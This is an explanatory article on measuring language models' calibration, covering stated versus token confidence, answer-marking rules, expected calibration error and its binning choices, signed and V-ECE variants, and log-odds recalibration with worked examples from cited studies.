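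The AUROC comparison also depends on the context. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, well above token confidence after the bare question (0.568) but below token confidence after the original prompt (0.757). The better method clearly changed in 8 combinations, and in 5 more it changed by an amount that could be chance.

Published studies use both kinds of context. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve studies with fifteen comparisons between stated confidence and a probability-based measure. In nine comparisons, the probability-based measure came from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and in the other six it came from one that did. Kim and Kang had to infer some of these contexts because four of the fifteen descriptions did not fully specify them. The review wasn't a representative survey, so it doesn't show how common each practice is.

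Stated confidence also depends on details unrelated to whether the answer is right. Kim and Kang inserted answers after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, models gave the main form 11 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. The main form was also closer to what the models tended to write themselves.

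The models barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones. They gave the reference answer 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs the two received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. When a model had answered incorrectly, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's. The prompt didn't identify the source of the inserted answers, so this preference can't depend on that information, unlike the effect Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found when they moved answers between the user's turn and the model's.

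These results suggest that a stated percentage partly reflects how familiar an answer looks to the model. When a researcher asks a model to check an answer from another source, a low number could mean either that the answer is probably wrong, or only that the model would have worded it differently.

### Which answers count as right

Every calibration measure also depends on how answers are marked. Multiple-choice questions have a fixed answer key, but short written answers need a rule for deciding whether, for example, "April 1912" matches a reference answer of "1912". An *exact match* rule marks it wrong, while a *containment* rule marks it right because one text contains the other. A stricter rule lowers accuracy and leaves confidence unchanged, so it always moves the signed gap towards overconfidence. If a stricter rule rejected 50 of the 825 right answers in the two-group example, accuracy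 would fall to 77.5%, and the system would go from 3 points underconfident to 2 points overconfident.

Changes in real data can be larger. Kim and Kang normally scored answers by containment. When they switched to exact match on three of their four question sets, average accuracy fell from 49.3% to 38.7%, which moves any signed gap by 10.6 points. They left out the fourth set, TruthfulQA, because every model's accuracy on it fell below 5%. At that accuracy, almost any confidence would count as overconfidence.

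The stricter rule can also change which kind of confidence looks better calibrated. Suppose a model's token confidence is 15%, its stated confidence is 85% and its accuracy falls from 49% to 39%. The token confidence is now 24 points too low instead of 34, while the stated confidence is 46 points too high instead of 36. The gap between the two errors grows from 2 points to 22, in favor of token confidence. If the token confidence is 73% instead, both confidence numbers are above accuracy, so both errors grow by 10 points and the gap stays at 12.

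Kim and Kang found that exact match changed the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 18.1 points, always in favor of token confidence, when they calculated token confidence after the bare question. When they calculated it after the original prompt, the difference changed by only 0.5 points.

Many studies use more flexible rules. Some count an answer as right when the number of words it shares with the reference passes a chosen threshold. Others ask a language model to judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared such rules with human judgments of 450 answers, each marked by four people. Language-model judges were among the rules that agreed best with the people. Most rules based on shared words agreed poorly, and the results of some depended heavily on the threshold.

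Even a good judge needs instructions for grading partial answers. FutureSim (Goel et al.) instructs the judge to accept an answer that is more specific than the reference and reject one that is vaguer. The containment rule accepts both kinds of answer, as long as one text contains the other.

Evaluators can favor a result by choosing a particular marking rule. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) deliberately looked for the marking rule that most improved the ranking of each method for measuring uncertainty, and found that the choice could move a method up. The paper recommends caution even with language-model judges, whose verdicts can vary from run to run. Its results concern rankings of methods, not whether a model is overconfident.

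### How much each choice matters

Kim and Kang compared the effects of four choices on the same data. The table shows how much each choice changed the difference between stated and token confidence, as an average of absolute changes. ECE and AUROC each have two columns, one for each place where the researchers calculated token confidence.

| Choice | ECE, bare question | ECE, original prompt | AUROC, bare question | AUROC, original prompt |
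|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context of the token probability | 28.7 points | 28.7 points | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Exact match instead of containment | 18.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| First token only instead of all tokens | 5.4 points | 6.0 points | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| Other ways of estimating the ECE | 0.5 to 2.7 points | 0.4 to 1.0 points | none | none |

(The context has only one value for each measure because it is the change between the two prompts. The figures for exact match leave out TruthfulQA.)

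The average difference in ECE between the two kinds of confidence was 30.4 points after the bare question, and changing the context moved the comparison by almost that much. The method of estimating ECE, which statisticians have studied more, mattered least here. That may not hold for models whose confidence is already close to their accuracy, where a change of 2 or 3 points could decide whether they look overconfident or underconfident.

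Recalibrating token confidence doesn't remove its dependence on context. Kim and Kang fitted a correction that turned token confidence into well-calibrated probabilities after one prompt, then applied it to the same answers after the other prompt. In all 20 combinations, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted to the right prompt. With the more flexible of two correction methods, the score rose by an average of 0.124 when the correction was transferred in one direction and 0.149 in the other, compared with properly fitted scores of 0.170 to 0.196. A company that sets its model to decline questions below a certain token confidence would have to choose that threshold again whenever it substantially changed the prompt.

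## Expected calibration error and the choice of bins

Once researchers choose a confidence number and a marking rule, they usually summarize the results with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. The ECE alone can't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, and its size depends partly on the bins and the number of answers.

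### The same ECE for opposite errors

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, asked chatbots from 2023 to state their confidence as a percentage with each answer, on 100 items per task. GPT-4 judged whether sentences were positive or negative with 92% accuracy and an average confidence of 78.5%. GPT-3.5 identified names in text with 83% accuracy and an average confidence of 95.5%. GPT-4 was underconfident and GPT-3.5 was overconfident, but their ECEs were almost the same, at 13.5 and 12.7 points.

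Accuracy can show whether an ECE reflects overconfidence or underconfidence only when accuracy is so low or so high that a gap of that size is possible in just one direction, as on Humanity's Last Exam. At an accuracy of 70% or 80%, an ECE of 13 points could reflect either.

### Errors that cancel within a bin

Within each bin, the ECE compares one average confidence with one accuracy. Errors in opposite directions therefore offset each other before the absolute value makes them positive. If the two-group example has a single bin, the ECE is

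$$|0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 4| = |-5 + 2| = 3 \text{ points}$$

If each group has its own bin, the absolute values come first, and the two errors add up to the 7 points found earlier.

Merging bins can never raise the ECE, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. With one bin, the ECE is the absolute value of the signed gap, which is the lowest value any choice of bins can give.

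The ECE depends on where the bins are as well as how many there are. Two equal-width bins, split at 50%, would put both groups in the upper bin, and the ECE would still be 3 points. Three equal-width bins would separate the groups and raise the ECE to 7 points.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024) explain in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* that, with an unlimited number of answers, binning could only understate the true calibration error or match it. This favors many narrow bins, but real tests have a limited number of answers, and each narrow bin contains few of them.

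### Gaps that come from chance

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 300 answers, all with confidence close to 50%, and they fall evenly into ten narrow bins. About 15 of the 30 answers in each bin should be right. But 30 coin tosses rarely give exactly 15 heads, and the number of right answers varies in the same way. The standard deviation of the accuracy in one bin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} = 0.091$$

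For a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the expected value is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is 0.073 here. Some bins come out above 50% and others below, but these differences don't cancel because ECE uses their absolute values. The system therefore has an average ECE of about 7 points, although its true calibration error is zero.

If the 300 answers covered the whole scale from 0% to 100%, the average would be about 6 points, because accuracy varies less by chance when it is close to 0% or 100%. The inflation grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so 3,000 answers near 50% would give about 2 points.

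Chance matters much less when the true error is large. The next table assumes 30 answers per bin, an accuracy near 50% and a true gap of the same size and direction in every bin.

| True gap in every bin | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 7 points |
| 5 points | 8 points |
| 10 points | 11 points |
| 20 points | 20 points |

If the true gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, chance can only raise the average observed gap, because expected calibration error counts gaps in either direction as positive. Chance hardly changes the average when the true gap is 20 points, since it makes some observed gaps larger and others smaller.

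*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect with a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated model. Each simulation had 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins, and the confidences were distributed like those of a real image classifier. The paper's version of the ECE, which squares the gaps, was consistently large. The researchers found that the inflation was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

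The inflation depends on accuracy, so it can also distort comparisons between models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared image classifiers of one family after correcting their average confidence. The number of bins determined whether the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones.

Cancellation lowers the ECE and chance raises it, so the observed value can be above or below the true error. Futami and Fujisawa derived the number of bins that best balances these two effects when confidence varies continuously. This number grows with the cube root of the number of answers, and the remaining error in the estimate shrinks at the same rate, so halving that error takes eight times as many answers.

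### The same confidence for every answer

In the two-group example, changing every confidence to 82.5%, the system's overall accuracy, reduced the ECE to zero. Using more bins wouldn't reveal the problem, because all the answers would still fall into the same bin. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes the same weakness.

In a small benchmark on bird classification, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimated the sizes of genera, families and orders, with 54 questions per model. GPT-4o had the best ECE because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy, although Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the most accurate estimates. With so few questions, GPT-4o's match may have been partly luck.

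*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared different kinds of confidence on 842 questions, which the models answered correctly 28% of the time. After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated answers, mainly because it stayed close to the average accuracy. The recalibrated stated confidence never went above 50% in nine of the ten test settings. But agreement did about twice as well on *resolution*, which measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence, and it had the best Brier score.

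Models that are nearly always right can get a low ECE just by being sure of everything, a weakness of the metric that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also notes. In Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both averaged 99.8% confidence on math word problems. GPT-4 had an ECE of 7 points because it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 75 because it was right only 25% of the time.

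### Few confidence values and bin edges

Bins make most sense for confidences that vary smoothly, but the confidences that models state usually cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used just eight values when classifying a set of sentences as positive or negative, and that more than half of its confidences were exactly 95%.

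Round numbers such as 80% and 90% lie on the edges of ten equal-width bins, so the ECE can depend on whether the code puts an edge value in the bin above or the bin below. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 90% confidence, of which 475 are right, and 500 at 95%, of which 450 are right. It is underconfident by 5 points at 90% and overconfident by 5 points at 95%. If the code puts the 90% answers in the upper bin with the 95% answers, the two errors cancel and the ECE is 0. If it puts them in the lower bin, the ECE is 5 points.

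If each bin includes its upper edge, as in Futami and Fujisawa's definition, the 90% answers fall into the bin from 80% to 90%, separate from the other group, and the ECE is 5 points. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, both groups fall into the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 92.5%, so the ECE is zero.

A researcher can avoid the problem by giving each distinct value its own bin. Errors at different values then can't cancel each other out, although chance still affects the results for values that the model rarely uses. This can show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at its most common values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100% on 68% of Dai and Wang's questions and was right on 79% of those. That 21-point gap accounts for about 14 of the 15 points in the model's ECE, and it is all overconfidence because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

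Merdjanovska and colleagues tried to get more varied confidences from the same responses. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to the other digits it could have written. They calculated the average over those digits:

$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \times P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \times P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

If the tens digit has an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, it contributes 88 on average. If the units digit is certain to be 5, the confidence is 88 + 5 = 93%. On the sentences, the number of distinct confidence values from Qwen3-32B rose from 8 to 630. Averaged over four data sets, its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670, but its ECE barely changed, from 23.5 to 23.4 points. Having so few values had made it hard to choose a threshold for rejecting answers, but it had not caused the calibration error.

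### Equal-count bins, debiasing and smoothing

One of several ways to reduce the ECE's dependence on bins is to use *equal-count bins*, which each contain the same number of answers instead of covering equally wide ranges of confidence. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that these gave estimates closer to the true error.

They also proposed ECE-sweep, a method for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next, then uses the last number for which it did. This assumes that a system really is more accurate when it is more confident, and that any dip is due to chance. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the method for language models. Any equal-count method is difficult to apply to stated confidence, because answers with identical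 confidence have to go in the same bin, so the bins can't be equal when 68% of a model's answers have the same value.

A *debiased* estimator keeps the bins but subtracts the amount that chance adds on average. The usual version starts with the squared gap in each bin. For a bin with $n_m$ answers, accuracy $a_m$ and mean confidence $c_m$, the corrected value is

$$(a_m - c_m)^2 - \frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m - 1}$$

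In the calibrated system with 30 answers per bin, the squared gap and the correction both average 0.0083, so the corrected squared gap averages zero, though it can be negative in a particular test. In the two-group example, the correction lowers the root-mean-square gap only from 7.6 to 7.4 points, because each group has 500 answers.

Roelofs and colleagues found debiasing more accurate for perfectly calibrated models and ECE-sweep more accurate for miscalibrated ones. They also checked whether the choice of estimator affected which of three recalibration methods they would choose for each of ten image classifiers. The standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and ECE-sweep did so for seven.

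*Smoothed ECE* has no bins. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the differences between marks and confidences over nearby answers, giving less weight to more distant answers. The standard version sets the width of this neighborhood automatically. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes it at 5 percentage points so the results are comparable with ECE computed with bins of that width.

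*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) notes that smoothing removes the choice of how many bins to use but keeps the ECE's other main drawbacks. The result still has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. A system that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, still scores zero, because the differences between confidence and correctness all fall at the same point and cancel out.

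### Signed versions

Without the absolute values, the error's sign shows whether a system is overconfident or underconfident overall. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro call this the *net calibration error*, and Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, call it the *signed ECE*. Both subtract confidence from accuracy, so a positive value means underconfidence, whereas a positive signed gap means overconfidence.

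Apart from the sign, these measures are the same as the signed gap. The choice of bins has no effect on the result, because each bin contributes the sum of its marks minus the sum of its confidences, and these differences add up to the difference for the whole test. Chance still makes the result vary, but doesn't push it away from zero on average.

With a signed error, overconfidence and underconfidence can now cancel across the whole scale. The noisy model described earlier was underconfident by 7.5 points on the half of its answers given at 60% and overconfident by 7.5 points on the half given at 90%. Its ECE is 7.5 points, but its signed gap is zero. Both papers acknowledge that a signed error of zero can hide poor calibration, and both also report the ordinary ECE.

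Seligmann and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in practice. In their tests of image and text classifiers, the signed and unsigned errors were usually almost the same size, because most models erred in one direction for nearly all predictions. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's results for language models are mostly consistent with this. The two measures differed by less than half a point in seven of ten combinations of model and task. In the other three, all from the task of judging sentences, they differed by 3.0 to 3.4 points.

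GPT-3.5 is the most striking of those three, with an ECE of 3.55 points and a net error of only 0.15. Opposite errors seem to be canceling out, but chance alone could produce an ECE this large. A calibrated model that was right 77% of the time on 100 items would have an average ECE of about 3.4 points even if all its answers fell into one bin, and more if they were spread over several.

### V-ECE

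To stop opposite errors from canceling, an estimator has to add them up separately. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, do this without bins. Let $a(p)$ be the true accuracy of answers given with confidence $p$. For answer confidence, the two parts are

$$\text{overconfident error} = \text{average of } \max(p - a(p),\, 0)$$

$$\text{underconfident error} = \text{average of } \max(a(p) - p,\, 0)$$

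Each part is an average over all answers, with those that err in the other direction counted as zero. The two parts add up to the ECE, and the overconfident part minus the underconfident part is the signed gap. In the two-group example, the overconfident part is 0.5 × 4 = 2 points and the underconfident part is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, so the ECE is 7 points and the signed gap is −3 points.

The difficulty is that nobody knows $a(p)$. A researcher who estimates it from the same answers will mistake chance for error in both directions. In the perfectly calibrated system with 300 answers, this would produce about 3.6 points of overconfidence and 3.6 of underconfidence. V-ECE avoids the problem by using different answers to find the direction of the error and to measure its size:

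1. Divide the answers at random into five parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, fit a curve that estimates accuracy at each level of confidence.
3. For each answer in the part set aside, check whether the curve is above or below the stated confidence. If it is below, add $p_i - y_i$ to the overconfident total. If it is above, add $y_i - p_i$ to the underconfident total.
4. Repeat until each part has had its turn, then divide both totals by the number of answers.

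The curve only has to be on the correct side of the stated confidence. If it is, the answer adds the true gap to the total on average, and if it is on the wrong side, the answer subtracts that gap. A poor curve can therefore only make the expected total too low, while a poor choice of bins can make an ordinary ECE too low or too high.

Berta and colleagues tested estimates of the total error on 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data. They generated new outcomes from known probabilities so they could compare each estimate with the true error. ECE with 15 equal-width bins was too high in nearly nine out of ten runs, typically by a third, and smoothed ECE was too high about as often. ECE with equal-count bins was too high in three out of four runs, and V-ECE in about one out of four. V-ECE's typical estimate was about 16% too low.

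The older estimators ranked the classifiers on each data set more accurately than V-ECE did, because overstating every model's error by a similar amount doesn't change their order. Berta and colleagues illustrated the separation of overconfident and underconfident error only on simulated data, so it has less support than the estimate of total error. None of these experiments used confidences from language models, and even the smallest test in the main comparison had more than 900 predictions.

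They treat a confidence below 50% as a prediction that the answer is wrong, which can change the result on hard tests. Suppose a model gives 30% confidence to answers that are right 10% of the time. In the ordinary sense, it is overconfident by 20 points. Under their definition, it is underconfident, because it predicted "wrong" with 70% confidence and was correct 90% of the time. The formulas above keep the ordinary meaning for answer confidence, while their definition suits event probabilities.

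### How much the bins matter in practice

In several recent studies of language models, the choice of bins made little difference. Changing the ECE estimator moved Kim and Kang's comparison of stated and token confidence by only 0.5 to 2.7 points, less than a tenth of the effect of changing the prompt. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) tested confidence methods for AI agents, and the same method had the lowest or tied-lowest ECE with 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20 bins of either type, except in one case, where it was one point behind.

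These results are compatible with the theory. Kim and Kang's average ECEs were 31 to 43 points, and each combination of model and question set had more than 700 answers, so chance adds almost nothing to the errors. Token confidence was nearly always too low in one context and too high in the other, and errors in the same direction can't cancel. Any inflation that affects stated and token confidence equally also disappears when one ECE is subtracted from the other.

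The choice of bins affects ECE more as calibration improves. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports the ECE of one model's confidence scores before and after two corrections. The corrections were temperature scaling, which multiplies all log-odds by one fitted number, and isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises.

| Confidence scores | ECE, 5 equal-width bins | ECE, 20 equal-width bins | Increase |
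|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 13.3 points | 15.6 points | 17% |
| After isotonic regression | 9.6 points | 11.6 points | 21% |
| After temperature scaling | 6.5 points | 9.0 points | 38% |

The three methods ranked in the same order with every set of bins. But temperature scaling's lead over isotonic regression shrank from 3.1 points with five equal-width bins to 1.4 with ten equal-count bins, so a smaller lead might have disappeared.

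The calibration errors were much smaller in the cases where the choice of bins reversed a conclusion. Some of the corrected image classifiers that Minderer and colleagues compared had ECEs of only 2 or 3 points. On small tests, the choice of bins can also matter for language models with larger ECEs.

On ConfidenceBench, which has 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 6.9 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an ECE of 8.6. On a test of that size, a perfectly calibrated model that was right about 80% of the time, with its answers spread evenly over five bins, would still have an average ECE of about 5 points. The 1.7-point difference is therefore weak evidence that Claude was better calibrated. The finding that Claude was underconfident comes from the signed gap, which doesn't depend on bins, so it doesn't have this problem.

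## Measuring the gap in probabilities or in log-odds

The signed gap depends on the scale, but not on bins. A researcher can subtract accuracy from confidence in percentage points, or convert both to log-odds before subtracting. In the two-group example, the system is underconfident in percentage points and overconfident in log-odds.

| Confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points | Log-odds of confidence | Log-odds of accuracy | Gap in log-odds |
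|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | −10 | 0.41 | 0.85 | −0.44 |
| 99% | 95% | +4 | 4.60 | 2.94 | +1.65 |
| Average | | −3 | | | +0.60 |

(The log-odds are rounded separately.)

The two scales disagree because they treat rare errors differently. A gap in percentage points is the difference between the actual and implied number of errors per 100 answers, while a gap in log-odds measures the factor by which the odds are wrong. At 99% confidence, the system makes five errors per 100 answers instead of the one its confidence implies. The gap is only 4 points, but the odds of being right are 19 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, a factor of 5.2. At 60% confidence, it makes 30 errors instead of 40, a gap of 10 points. The odds are then 2.3 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, a factor of only 1.6.

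The average gap in log-odds depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Each answer is marked 0 or 1, and both have infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to calculate an accuracy for each group before converting it. If all 1,000 answers form one group, the mean confidence of 79.5% has log-odds of 1.36 and the accuracy of 82.5% has log-odds of 1.55. The system is then underconfident in log-odds, by 0.20, as well as in probabilities. It looks overconfident in log-odds only if the 60% and 99% answers stay in separate groups.

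### The linear log-odds model

Researchers can avoid grouping by fitting a line. If $p$ is the stated confidence and $q$ is how often answers with that confidence are right, the *linear log-odds model* is

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $b$ is the calibration slope and $a$ is the intercept. The method, also called *logistic recalibration*, is the same as Platt scaling, the general form of extremizing. Logistic regression fits the line to the individual marks by minimizing log loss. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave every confidence unchanged. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) extends the model to questions with more than two outcomes by fitting a line for each outcome against a baseline outcome.

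In the two-group example, there are only two confidence values, so the line passes exactly through both points:

$$b = \frac{2.94 - 0.85}{4.60 - 0.41} = 0.50 \qquad a = 0.85 - 0.50 \times 0.41 = 0.64$$

The slope of 0.50 means the confidences are too spread out. A difference of 1 in the log-odds of confidence corresponds to a difference of only 0.50 in the log-odds of accuracy. The slope's standard error is about 0.05, so chance can't explain why the slope is below 1. The intercept of 0.64 is the log-odds of accuracy at 50% confidence, where the log-odds of confidence are zero, and it corresponds to an accuracy of 66%.

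Confidence and accuracy are equal where the line crosses the diagonal, at log-odds of $a/(1-b)$ = 1.29, or about 78%. The system is underconfident below that point and overconfident above it. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* describes this kind of line by its slope and crossing point instead of its slope and intercept, which makes the switch from underconfidence to overconfidence easier to see. But the system reports only two confidence levels, 60% and 99%, so its crossing point depends on assuming that the line is straight between them.

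Another common measure fixes the slope at 1 and fits only the intercept. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether predicted medical risks are too high or too low on average. In the two-group example, this intercept is +0.25, because adding 0.25 to the log-odds of every answer raises the mean confidence from 79.5% to 82.5%. A positive intercept means underconfidence.

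This measure always has the same direction as the signed gap, because it is the shift that makes mean confidence equal to accuracy. Using log-odds therefore doesn't always make a system look overconfident.

In the formula above, a positive intercept with a slope of 1 means that answers are right more often than their confidence implies, or underconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses the same formula but describes a positive intercept as overconfidence.

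### Extreme forecasts and a tilt towards "yes"

For event probabilities, the slope and the intercept measure different errors. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too far from 50% in both directions (*over-extremity*). A negative intercept means that they are generally too high, or biased towards "yes".

Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, simulated forecasters who make these mistakes. A "Hedger" multiplies the correct log-odds by 0.25, a "Boaster" multiplies them by 2, and a "Biased" forecaster doubles the odds of "yes". Without random noise, their forecasts would be as follows:

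| True chance of "yes" | Hedger | Boaster | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 6% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 59% | 94% | 89% |
| Calibration slope | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Intercept | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |

The Hedger is underconfident and the Boaster is overconfident, but neither word describes the Biased forecaster well. When the true chance of "yes" is 80%, the Biased forecaster gives it 89%, which is overconfident. When the true chance of "yes" is 20%, the forecaster gives it 33%. That leaves "no" with 67%, although "no" is right 80% of the time, so in this case the forecaster is underconfident.

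Some researchers still use "overconfident" and "underconfident" to describe a tilt. Murphy writes that a model tends to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions based on the data service DBnomics. He uses a separate constant for each source, which can correct tilts that differ between sources but not differences in how over-extreme the forecasts are.

### Biological hypotheses

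*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a log-odds correction can improve current models' forecasts. Each question presented a biological hypothesis with results from related experiments, and the model gave the probability that a further experiment supported the hypothesis. The test had 2,000 questions in each of three fields, and half of the hypotheses were supported. A constant forecast of 50% had a Brier score of 0.25.

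The researchers fitted a slope and an intercept for each model and field on half of the questions and applied them to the other half, then swapped the halves. The correction lowered the Brier scores of models with no training on the task by 0.077 to 0.102:

| Model | Brier score as stated | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 |
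| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 |

None of the four models beat the constant forecast before the correction, but all did afterwards. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003, so the models had ranked the hypotheses usefully but put their probabilities on the wrong scale. Three versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained on the task improved by only 0.001 to 0.007, because they were already well calibrated.

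The gain also varied between fields. Claude Opus 5's score improved from 0.338 to 0.223 on questions about the effects of drugs on cancer cells, but only from 0.202 to 0.197 on questions about links between genetic variants and traits. This kind of correction requires known outcomes from similar questions, and Igoe and colleagues warn that it may fail when the questions change.

They call the uncorrected models underconfident because the models' stated chances of "supported" were too low. This tilt towards "not supported" can make a model overconfident when it gives that answer. Telling the models to assume that half of the hypotheses were supported improved calibration modestly, which suggests that the tilt caused at least some of the miscalibration. It also made the models worse at ranking the hypotheses.

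A different slope in the same study indicates overreaction. Igoe and colleagues measured how far each new experimental result moved a model's log-odds and compared this with the change in the odds that the hypothesis was supported. A slope of 1 would mean the changes were the right size on average. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also had slopes below 1. Random variation in the stated probabilities lowers these slopes, as the researchers note, so part of the apparent overreaction may be noise.

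### People who learn from an underconfident AI

Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the linear log-odds model to study both people and an AI system in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*. They asked 300 people without medical training to judge the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. The participants were right about 70% of the time but often gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and their slopes averaged less than 0.3. With a slope of 0.29 and no tilt, events that someone gives a 90% chance happen only about 65% of the time.

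The participants then practised with an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. The classifier was underconfident because it had learned from people's probability judgments. The researchers made a second version of its output by correcting the slope but not the intercept, so that each image stayed on the same side of 50%. This reduced the calibration error (the mean squared gap within bins) from 0.036 to 0.005 without changing the accuracy.

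One group saw the original probabilities, a second saw the corrected ones, and a third saw only the classifier's verdicts. In a later test without the AI, the first group's slope had risen from 0.29 to 0.55, while the second group's stayed at 0.28 and the third group's rose only slightly. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in all three groups, so the first group seems to have learned to give less extreme probabilities in general, rather than to recognize which cells were hard to judge.

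### How bold forecasts can be

Because constant forecasts can be calibrated without being useful, Guthrie and Franck look for the boldest forecasts that the data still support, which they call *boldness-recalibration*. The method has three steps:

1. Compare a model in which the forecasts are calibrated with one in which the slope and intercept can take any value. The two start with equal probability, and the second has a penalty for its two extra parameters.
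2. Choose a minimum for the resulting probability that the forecasts are calibrated, such as 95%.
3. Among all slopes and intercepts that meet this minimum, choose the pair that spreads the adjusted forecasts out the most.

The test used FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for 868 ice hockey games, which originally gave the home team between a 26% and 78% chance of winning. An ordinary fit gave a slope of 1.40 and widened the range to between 18% and 84%. Boldness-recalibration with a 95% minimum used a slope of 1.96 and widened it to between 10% and 91%. The Brier score hardly changed, from 0.236 originally to 0.235 with the ordinary fit and 0.233 with boldness-recalibration. For random forecasts in the same original range, the ordinary fit gave a slope of 0.07 and narrowed the range to between 51% and 56%.

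The fitted slope of 1.40 suggests that FiveThirtyEight was underconfident, but the same method gave its original forecasts a 99% probability of being calibrated. The data could not settle the question because the forecasts covered only a narrow part of the log-odds scale. A slope fitted to a few hundred forecasts near 50% needs a margin of error before it can be used to judge overconfidence or underconfidence.

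### When probabilities are the better scale

Gaps in percentage points are the right measure for anyone who needs to know how many errors to expect. In the two-group example, the stated confidences imply 200 errors among the 60% answers and 5 among the 99% answers, but the system makes 175 errors in total, not 205. A company that pays someone to correct each error would budget for 30 more corrections than it needs, so for this purpose the system is underconfident.

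Log-odds can also exaggerate differences that have little practical effect. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% changes the log-odds by 2.3, about as much as going from 50% to 91%. In 1,000 answers, the first change lowers the expected number of errors from 1 to 0.1, and the second lowers it from 500 to about 90. If all errors are equally harmful, the second change matters far more, even though the two are about equal in log-odds.

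### When log-odds are the better scale

Log-odds are better suited to combining evidence. Suppose a user finds new evidence that is 20 times as likely to appear if the system's answer is wrong as if it is right. The user should divide the odds of the answer being right by 20.

| Stated confidence | After the evidence, based on confidence | After the evidence, based on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 10% |
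| 99% | 83% | 49% |

The 10-point error at 60% shrinks to about 3 points, while the 4-point error at 99% grows to about 34. In the second case, the user would still trust an answer that is now slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Neither error changes size in log-odds, because a given piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting point.

In betting, the better scale depends on the terms of the bet. Suppose that for each of the system's answers, someone buys a contract that pays $1 if the answer is right, at a price equal to the stated confidence. The average profit per contract is accuracy minus confidence, so on average the buyer gains 10 cents on each 60% answer and loses 4 cents on each 99% answer. Over all 1,000 answers, the profit is $30.

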